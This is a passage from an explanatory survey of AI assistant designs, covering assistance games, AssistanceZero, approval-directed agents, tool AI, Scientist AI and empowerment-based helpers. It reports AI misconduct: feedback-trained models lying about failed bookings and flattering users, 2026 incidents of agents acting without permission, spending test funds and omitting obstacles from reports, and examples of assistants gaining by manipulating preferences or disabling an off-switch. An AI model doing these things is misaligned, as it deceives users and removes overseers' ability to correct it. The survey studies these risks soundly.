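If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, exposing him loses the system 100 once and gains it 100 at every later step. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the game never ends, a planner with discount factor γ exposes him whenever 100γ/(1 − γ) > 100, which means γ > 1/2. Most long-term planners have a γ well above that. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can be permanently changed from one to the other. If the change makes a higher long-run average reward possible, a system with a long enough horizon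 will cause it.

A standard assistance game goes by Bob's initial preferences by design. This seems safer, but it can lead to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the system's best policy is to keep him that way, and to bring him back if he loses interest.

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can even end up changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, although by then he rates every step at −10.

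A shorter horizon prevents some of this influence, because the system has less time to bring about a change or benefit from it. But it can also encourage other kinds. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because users' loss of trust comes later. One that plans further ahead will account for that loss and avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

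The paper compares eight ways to define the objective, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The requirement in the last row of the table, that every possible version of the person must be at least as well off, rules out manipulating Bob. It would also rule out much good teaching and therapy, since these could fail the requirement if even one version of the person preferred to be left alone. This is partly because the mathematics is the same for good and bad influence. The same numbers might describe a teacher introducing Bob to a subject he initially disliked, which most people would welcome.

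*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and in total over a period. The appropriate comparison depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be the influence of a human tutor. Such limits would slow any manipulation and give people more time to notice it. However, enforcing them would require a reliable measure of preferences, and a system could still cause a change within the limits that the person would regret.

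### Training on approval

Many current AI systems learn from people's ratings of their output, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training rewards whatever people rate highly, including output that misled them into rating it highly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered emotional support, travel booking, advice about a risky choice, and politics. At first, the models' behavior was almost entirely acceptable. Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to tell users what they wanted to hear, to play down risks, and to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, which users could not check.

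The researchers also varied how many of the simulated users seeking emotional support would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent would, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and treated everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

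Countermeasures only partly worked. Adding conventional safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, had little effect. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the assistant shifted from lying to subtler behaviour, such as discouraging the user from making the trip. Williams and colleagues used small models from 2024 and did not test with real users, so their results are weak evidence of how often today's systems do this. They are better evidence that approval training can produce such behaviour when some users reward it.

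An assistant that solves an assistance game gains nothing by lying about the booking, because its reward depends on whether the human actually has a ticket. *AssistanceZero* presents this as an advantage over training on feedback. Emmons and colleagues give a similar example, in which the assistant tries to install software with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the human then runs an experiment, they earn 1 if the installation worked and lose 2 if it failed. Without error reporting, the human should not run the experiment and earns 0. With error reporting, the human runs it only when the installation worked and earns 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns error reporting on.

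The shared reward therefore removes the incentive to win approval by misleading people. The assistant still has an incentive to hide information when that leads to better decisions, and to change the person's preferences when the objective counts the new preferences. The advantage also depends on designers being able to train the assistant on the true reward. They can do this in a simulation, where they write θ down and compute the reward from it, but with real people they have to estimate θ. If they estimate it from ratings without accounting for misleading output, the incentive to mislead returns.

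### Effects on judgement in real use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is not a solution to an assistance game, but it is an assistant that people actually use. The researchers counted conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

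Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The assistant more often confirmed what users already believed than invented falsehoods, and users often came back for more confirmation.

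The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to mention it. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these people would have reached the same beliefs without an assistant. Another Claude model classified the conversations, though its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time.

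In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but a change in who submits ratings could explain it. They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This could mean that people like being misled in the short term, or that some of them really want to hand over decisions. An assistant that infers θ from ratings would have to tell these explanations apart, but a thumbs-up is consistent with both.

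## Assistants that have been built and tested

Ratings are a poor measure of help, but in some tasks researchers can directly track how much of the human's goal gets done. *AssistanceZero* uses such a task in Minecraft, a video game where players build with blocks. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20.

### The building game

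The human and the assistant work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The objective parameter θ is a house that only the human can see. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The researchers tested the assistant on houses that were not used in training.

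Both players earn 1 when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and lose 1 when either gets it wrong. If the assistant gives a block probability p of being right, placing it earns an immediate reward of 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if the block is more likely to be right than wrong. Mistakes do little harm, because either player can break the wrong block and win the point back.

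Some kinds of help need very little knowledge of θ. Once the human has outlined the house, the assistant can dig out the foundation without knowing what material will go there, much as the cooking assistant could prepare the meat for either dish. It needs to know a lot more about the house to add decorations.

### Why a standard method failed

The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly based on the rewards it brings. The assistant's partner was a simulated human that imitated recorded players. PPO can easily learn to build a house it is shown, but when the house was hidden, the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

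They think the reward was too noisy to learn from. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant places is wrong, so the clearest thing it learns is to leave blocks alone. Even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point, and the human's actions also change the shared reward.

As one attempted fix, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can do the work instead. A shared reward gives it no such incentive, because a correct block counts the same whoever places it. Even with this change and an extra training signal for correct blocks, the best PPO assistant built only 7 per cent of the house.

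### Search with predictions

The algorithm that gives the paper its name extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search tries out sequences of moves on a model of the game before choosing a move. The rules of chess supply that model, but in an assistance game the human's next action and the value of each move both depend on θ, so the assistant has to predict them.

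Its network takes the history so far and produces four outputs: a probability for each of the assistant's own actions, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at each place in the finished house, and a probability for each possible human action. The search then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an assistant action, favouring actions that have looked good so far or that it has seldom tried.
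2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and updates its prediction of the house.
4. It scores the step by the average reward over the predicted houses.
5. When it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it adds the network's estimate of future reward and uses the total to revise the value of the earlier moves.

The assistant chooses among actions according to how often the search tried them. This approximates planning in an assistance game, using a network's estimate instead of an exact posterior. During training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the actual houses, human actions and rewards. The researchers can supply the correct house because they run the simulation.

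The table compares the assistants with the same simulated human over 1,000 houses kept for testing.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search while playing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

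With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated human did about a fifth less work, and more of the house got built. In a separate test, a version without memory, whose network saw only the current state of the grid, built nothing useful on balance, even though that state recorded who had last changed each block.

### Choosing a simulated human

An assistant that works well with one simulated human may be useless to real people, so the researchers built eight human models and compared them with real players. They trained two with reinforcement learning to maximize reward. One of these, trained with PPO, approximates the Boltzmann model. Three others imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions, half of which included an experienced player as assistant. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search, so the simulated human plans but favors moves that people tend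 to make.

| Human model | Error in predicting real players' actions | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-maximizing models built much faster than people and predicted their moves badly. The pure imitation model predicted moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell far behind real players. The piKL model came close to people on both measures.

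The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-maximizing models produced the worst. This is practical evidence that an unrealistic human model makes a worse assistant, even when the assistant has a correct list of possible rewards. The researchers also found that people's actions were easier to predict from the whole history than from the current state and goal, although the paper's definition of the game uses a simpler human model that depends only on the state and goal.

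### Real players

In the main comparison, the researchers compared the assistant trained with the piKL human to two others they built that resemble commercial products. The first predicts what a human builder would do next and does it when its confidence is high, much like a code completer. The second starts from the same network and learns to imitate recordings of an expert human assistant, a step developers call supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before training on people's ratings.

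The piKL human model needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the other two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26 per cent of the house.

Sixteen people then played the game. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The order of the conditions varied between participants, because people build a house faster when they have built it before. Nobody told them which assistant they had or whether the three assistants differed.

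Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, AssistanceZero built the walls too high, and after the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

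This is good evidence that an assistant trained in simulation can help real people, although 16 participants is a small sample. The participants were also unusually easy to help, because each had a definite house in mind and had already built it once. The assumption that the human knows θ was therefore nearly true.

The comparison with current training methods is less conclusive. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero practised in simulation with the true reward. The researchers did not train an assistant on people's ratings, partly because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left helped more than climbing. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of AssistanceZero's advantage would remain against one.

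### The better helper was the stronger planner

In this game, an assistant became more helpful by becoming more agentic. PPO and AssistanceZero had the same objective and the same simulated human, but AssistanceZero, which planned with predictions, was far more helpful. Knowing more about the goal does not seem to explain the difference by itself, because versions of PPO that were also trained to predict the house built no more than about 3 per cent of it.

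Switching off the search during play made no difference because the network had learned to imitate the search during training. The result therefore doesn't show that planning was unnecessary.

One game cannot establish that better help always takes more planning. PPO did so badly that the main comparison is nearly between a planner and an assistant that does nothing. Some simpler method might have done well. Planning also helps more with building a house than with tasks such as correcting spelling.

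The game provides even less evidence about risk, because the assistant could not do much harm in it. The assistant could undo its mistakes, had no off-switch to disable, and could not change which house the human wanted. Its success does show that researchers can build a capable solver of an assistance game.

### Guarantees for learning to assist

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding a good policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such guarantees for their repeated game, in which the assistant replies to the human's action each round without seeing the current preference.

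The number of possible policies makes this difficult. A human policy assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy assigns a reply to each human action. With six preferences and four actions for each player, there are 4⁶ × 4⁴ pairs of policies, or about a million. With 20 preferences, there are about 280 trillion.

The assistant's policy amounts to a list with one reply for each human action. Whatever their preference, the human can choose the action and reply on the list that best satisfy it. Adding another useful entry never makes the human worse off, but it helps less the more good entries the list already has. This form of diminishing returns is called submodularity, and it allows efficient methods to choose a list that gets within a known fraction of the best result without searching through all possible lists.

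Here the fraction is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. If the best fixed pair of policies would have earned 1,000 over a long game, the guarantee is about 632, minus a shortfall from learning. Over T rounds, that shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but halving that average takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

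The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. In each round, the human works out a good joint plan from all the earlier preferences and plays their part in it. They should change plans rarely, so that the assistant has time to catch up by trial and error. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods that adapt well to a changing target. Real people do not choose their actions this way, so the result is better evidence of what two cooperating programs could learn than of how quickly software would learn from its users.

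Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast programs that use random numbers could solve a large class of problems computer scientists generally believe to be intractable. This limit applies to the hardest games. Many others are easier, and Malik and colleagues solved small cooking games exactly.

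Even an assistant with exactly the right aim may thus have to give much less than the best possible help. Carey argued that real assistants would have to rely on approximations and that people need an off-switch for when these fail. The hardness result supports the first claim, since it rules out an efficient method that is close to optimal in every game, but it does not show that the approximations fail dangerously.

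### Language-model assistants

The assistants that most people use are language models, and their developers train them differently. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's ratings or on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests.

None of these steps requires the model to keep a posterior distribution over what its user wants. A language model may still ask a sensible question, but it does so because training made such questions more likely, not necessarily because it has calculated that the answer would be worth the delay.

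| | Assistance game | Training on ratings | Training on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | What the human actually wants | A response that people rate highly | A result that passes the check |
| When asking pays | When the answer could improve later decisions | When raters prefer a question | When the answer helps to pass the check |
| The human's part | A player whose actions are evidence about θ | A judge of responses | Often none during training |

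*AssistanceZero* criticizes training on ratings because this method usually compares single responses. A clarifying question is then compared with a full answer, even though the question's benefit only appears later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues found that assistants trained this way can mislead raters, which is a separate problem.

The paper also sketches how developers could turn a conversation into an assistance game. The messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the user, and another would read the hidden description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. The assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user had not noticed and no reason to hide them.

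This is still a proposal, and it would need the same components as any assistance game. The collection of tasks serves as the prior, the simulated user is the human model, and the judge supplies the reward. An assistant could do well in training and still fail real users if their requests differed from the collected tasks, or if it had learned to exploit the judge.

### Systems that exceeded their authority

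In 2026, several language-model systems went beyond what their users or developers had authorized. In September, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report, attributes the decision to internal tests that found problems with the limits on what the model did and with how it reported its work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and used outside services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to get the balance right.

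OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to company documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports.

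*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed two of the four as critical and took months to discover them. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes another case, in which a research agent spent test funds without permission and left this out of its report.

California sued OpenAI in November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they should not have. We cannot tell how often such failures happen without knowing the total number of tests.

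These cases show that calling a system an assistant does not make it safe. However, they do not test the assistance game, because the developers did not train these systems to solve one. A system that solved one would have had a reason to ask before using an outside service if it thought its user might object. If it had been confident that the user would approve, it too might have gone ahead, like the assistant that books the hotel without asking Alice.

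### Help that nobody asked for

Even competent and authorized help can be unwelcome. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation with help from an AI system or a colleague. In the first experiment, with 761 participants, people found help more threatening to their sense of competence when they had not requested it. This held for both helpers, though the difference was larger for the colleague. People found requested help more threatening from the AI system than from the colleague.

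A second experiment, with 571 participants, distinguished an AI system that offers help from one that delivers a finished draft unasked.

| How the help arrives | Feeling of threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks for it | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| The system offers and waits for an answer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| The system provides it automatically | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Higher numbers mean more threat or more willingness. Participants found both kinds of unrequested help more threatening than requested help, by about a third of a standard deviation, and offering help was no less threatening than acting without asking. People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept help and expected to use the system less, though this does not prove that the feeling caused the reluctance. Participants all responded to a short description without seeing how good the help was, and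 the results might differ after weeks of real use.

The result matters for assistance games because an assistant deciding whether to ask a question has to know how much asking would burden the human. A question can imply that someone is not coping, which designers would miss if they counted only the seconds it takes to answer. The Minecraft reward counts only blocks, so a player's wish to build the house alone does not affect it. An assistant could learn about such a wish only if the possible values of θ included it.

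People may mind unrequested help less if they have set the terms in advance. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding-car puzzles under three conditions. Some could press a button for help, some chose beforehand how long they could sit idle before help arrived, and some had no help. Each puzzle began with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent per second and five cents for each move the AI system made. Participants kept their average remaining budget as a bonus.

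People performed similarly with the button and the timer, but those with the timer viewed the AI system more positively. This does not contradict Harari and Amir, whose participants had agreed to nothing beforehand, because the people with the timer had chosen the delay themselves. The result is also weak evidence that people would welcome a timer at work, since each condition had only 22 people and the puzzle had little to do with anyone's professional pride.

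Both kinds of help reduced wasted moves, but neither significantly increased how much of the puzzles people solved. People with the timer also finished with less money than those with no help, though the difference was barely statistically significant. An assistant that measured its usefulness by how much people liked it would still have chosen the timer.

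## Designs that make a helper less agentic

The timer for help limited when the system could act but did not change how it planned. Other designs leave every action to the human, stop the assistant from judging its actions by their results, or have it plan without guessing what the human wants.

### Tools and question-answering systems

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, and his argument was reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Google Maps scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

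Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an agent by what each does after calculating which action would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. The agent carries out that action. The tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can choose whether the system then carries out the action or summarizes the calculation.

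A tool may therefore plan as hard as an agent. It is less agentic on the list by Chan and colleagues mainly because it affects the world only through a human. The causal test by Kenton and colleagues shows another difference. Suppose there are two routes home, and drivers always take the one the map does not recommend. An agent that aims to get drivers home quickly would recommend the slower route if it learned about this habit before settling on a policy. A tool would still recommend the faster route, because it scores the routes and not the effect of displaying them.

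The best argument for a tool is that a wrong objective does no damage until somebody acts on the result. In the earlier example of ten things that share 100 units of resources, a machine whose objective omitted one thing left almost nothing for that thing. A tool with the same objective would only print the plan, and a person who read it could notice the omission. Karnofsky also hoped that people could use tools to test any objective before giving it to an agent.

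One objection is that scoring the options may require new data, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replies that a tool can take its data as fixed and report which further data would help. Once its proposals had proved sound, designers could let it collect some kinds of data without review, though each such permission would make it a little more autonomous.

Human review can also fail. The writer Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a summary may omit the drawback that matters most to people, and that users check less as they grow to trust a system. The designers also have to decide what a good summary is. If they train the tool to write summaries that users accept, it learns to choose output for its effect on users. Williams and colleagues found that such training can produce misleading answers.

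Even a system that only answers questions can do this. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, worried that a system built to make correct predictions would make self-fulfilling ones. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the system predicts that it will survive, but a 95 per cent chance if the system predicts failure, because depositors will then withdraw their money. A system that picks the answer most likely to come true will predict failure, because that prediction has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 90 per cent for predicting survival. A system that estimates what would happen if nobody read its answer will instead predict survival.

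Gwern mainly argues that tools will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a human accounts for half the time a trading program takes to decide, then speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

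Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because the methods that learn which actions to take can also learn which data to study, how long to compute and which part of an image to examine. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

The economic argument is the more convincing of the two. A program that chooses which part of an image to examine is choosing an action, but that action has no effect outside the program, and Karnofsky's proposal doesn't forbid it. The claim that an agent does at least as well also applies only to the score the agent maximizes. If that score omits something people care about, the agent's extra freedom can make them worse off.

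Karnofsky later saw a greater risk that tools would prove infeasible, though he did not rule them out. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he says that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He also says that deep learning had made it much harder than he had expected to see how a program reaches its results.

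A related proposal divides the work among many systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of very capable AI usually assume a single utility-maximizing mind, an abstraction first developed to describe human decision-makers. He instead describes general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. A service that only translates or only designs circuits has a narrow scope, but people or another system would have to coordinate the services, and a system that coordinated them all could be as agentic as the single mind.

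### Choosing what the human would approve

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an assistant that chooses its own actions but does not judge them by their results. According to Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, it estimates the rating a human would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

An approval-directed chess program plays the moves that its human thinks are good, even if other moves would win. It looks ahead only as far as the human would when rating the move. If an action's effects changed in a way the human would not notice, the program would still make the same choice, while an assistant that pursued outcomes would choose differently.

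Approval direction gives an assistant a more lasting reason to defer than the assistance game does. In an assistance game, the assistant defers because it is unsure about θ, so it has less reason to defer as it learns. An approval-directed assistant that learns more about its human becomes surer that the human would give a low rating to disabling the off-switch, so it leaves the switch alone however confident it is in its own plan.

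An act-based agent needs to know less about people than a goal-directed one to avoid the worst actions. Arbital's *Act based agents* points out that even a very crude model of humans predicts that they would disapprove of being killed. Smaller mistakes should be easier to notice and correct. If the human rates actions carelessly out of apathy, Christiano expects the assistant to work half-heartedly, whereas a machine with a wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

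The human still has to choose ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant thinks that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that its human knows whether it will. If the human rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the assistant crosses. If the human instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0, the assistant takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

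Critics doubt that the design avoids the dangers of maximizing. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects such objections, including that the assistant still picks whichever action has the highest score. This is dangerous when the human's judgement has gaps. Suppose the human would mistakenly rate one harmful action above 999 good ones. An assistant that picked at random would take the harmful action once in 1,000 decisions on average, but one that maximizes the rating would take it every time.

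Christiano responds that the assistant's internal steps can be approval-directed too, so that it searches for actions only in ways the human would endorse. This would help if the human disapproved of the assistant searching for the human's blind spots and the assistant could recognize such searches. At some level, the assistant has to run ordinary code without checking for approval, but so does every program.

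The proposal also depends on the approval-directed assistant predicting how the human would rate an action on reflection, rather than trying to earn a high rating. The assistant therefore gains nothing by changing the human's mind afterwards, unlike a model trained on the ratings it receives.

Christiano hoped to build such assistants with a set of methods called Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA). *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* considers the idea without IDA, which its author never expected to work well. The assistant would miss good actions that its human could not recognize, so Christiano wanted to improve the human's judgement along with the assistant, for instance by giving the human more time and better help.

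### Explaining without acting

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI. It is meant to explain the world from observations without acting in it or trying to imitate or please people. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The outputs of both parts include estimates of uncertainty. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

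Bengio and his colleagues want the system to help human scientists and to act as a guardrail for AI agents that other people build. As a guardrail, it estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is low enough.

Suppose a theory with a 90 per cent probability implies that a chemical process is harmless, while a rival theory with a 10 per cent probability implies an even chance of an explosion. The overall chance of an explosion is then 5 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the process, while a system that relied only on the more probable theory would allow it. The drawback is that the guardrail blocks a process that is 95 per cent likely to be harmless.

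The guardrail needs a definition of harm, though not a full account of what a person wants, and it would not protect against harms that the definition omits. It also needs accurate probabilities for rare events, which it could only approximate, just as a real assistant can only approximate its posterior over θ.

The main objection is that a system that only predicts is easy to turn into one that acts. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would make a certain result most likely, and have a simple program carry out each answer. Commenters on Karnofsky's proposal made the same objection to tools. Gwern adds that GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents well although its developers had only trained it to predict text. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid such imitation, but its design cannot stop users from building an agent around it.

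### Helping people keep their options open

Another group of researchers designed assistants that still plan but don't infer the human's goals. These assistants try to increase the human's empowerment, a measure of how much the human's actions can affect what happens. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. An assistant could carry the person to the other end, but one that maximizes empowerment clears the path and lets the person decide where to go.

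For a person in state s who can take a sequence of T actions, A, and end up in a final state S, empowerment is

𝓔(s) = max I(A; S | s),

where I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the actions tells an observer about the final state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose the actions. If each action sequence reliably leads to one outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the person can reach. Someone who can reach two rooms has one bit of empowerment, and someone who can reach four has two. Opening a door adds nothing if the opening is too small for the person, or if it leads to a room they can already reach.

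Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated human, and the assistant could move them. The human always moved straight towards a goal when possible. For each starting position, they ran 100 trials with random goals. The table shows how often the human reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

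| Assistant | Human starts in a corner | Human starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every space in the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

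Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the goal, because the human then waited beside the block and gave the assistant no further movements to learn from. An assistant that maximized empowerment would move the block away to give the human more room. This is good evidence that the method works when the goal is missing, at least in a small grid. It is weaker evidence against assistance games, because an assistant with a better model of the human could have inferred from the waiting that the goal was under the block.

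Du and colleagues also tested a simpler measure of empowerment with people playing Lunar Lander. The assistant learned to keep the spacecraft stable, and the players landed it more often. This assistant did not do better than one that knew where the players wanted to land.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) extends the method to larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where it reports that the method can assist the other player. The paper uses a measure called effective empowerment, which depends on what the human actually does, not on the best the human could do. If someone presses two lift buttons equally often, and each button always leads to a different floor, the choice carries one bit of information about where the person ends up. If the lift goes to the wrong floor a quarter of the time, the choice carries only about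 0.19 bits, so the assistant has a reason to repair the lift.

The assistant maximizes the discounted sum of this quantity over time. Myers and colleagues point out that it may therefore act now to give the human more influence later. It still plans over a long horizon and acts directly, so it is about as agentic as an assistant that solves an assistance game.

Maximizing empowerment also relies on assumptions about what people want. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward that a Boltzmann-rational human earns. They assume that the human could eventually reach every state and that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states. A human in this model is as likely to want a flooded kitchen as a dry one. Since real people don't want all states equally, an assistant could spend effort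 making outcomes available that nobody would choose.

The method can also give the assistant an instrumental reason to stay switched on. Suppose the assistant adds one bit to the human's influence at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If nobody can switch it off, its total contribution is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 bits. If the human instead has a working off-switch and presses it with 1 per cent probability at each step, choosing whether to press it adds at most about 0.08 bits per step, but pressing it ends the assistant's contributions. The total is then at most 1.08/(1 − 0.99²), or about 54 bits, so the assistant does better by disabling the switch. Designers could prevent this by giving the off-switch a separate value, but they would then be specifying part of what people want.

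Other people can lose influence as well, because the objective counts only the user's. If the assistant clears its user's path by pushing the blocks in front of a neighbour's door, the user might be able to reach eight rooms instead of two, and the neighbour only one instead of eight. The user gains two bits of empowerment and the neighbour loses three, but the objective counts only the user's gain. Myers and colleagues note that related objectives can lead to antisocial behaviour in settings with people. Designers could make the objective the sum of everyone's empowerment, but the user would then get less help, and somebody would have to decide whose influence counts.

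### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a bargaining experiment to measure what people gain and lose when they keep control of the final decision. The 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined it. Players could not see what the chips were worth to the others, and received a bonus based on their gains.

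Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each and in a random order. All three kinds used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- the adviser recommended a move, which the player could change;
- the coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted;
- the delegate made the move itself, with no veto.

Players decided at every turn whether to use the help. The table shows what share of the maximum gain the groups achieved, and which kind of help players would choose if they played again. The result without help comes from an earlier study with 72 people.

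| Help available | Share of the greatest possible group gain | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 | 21.4% |
| Adviser | 0.543 | 44.0% |
| Coach | 0.563 | 15.2% |
| Delegate | 0.621 | 19.3% |

Groups with the delegate gained most, but the evidence is not strong. The difference from playing without help was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.10). Another weakness is that they compared their groups with people from another study, although both studies used the same recruitment criteria and pay.

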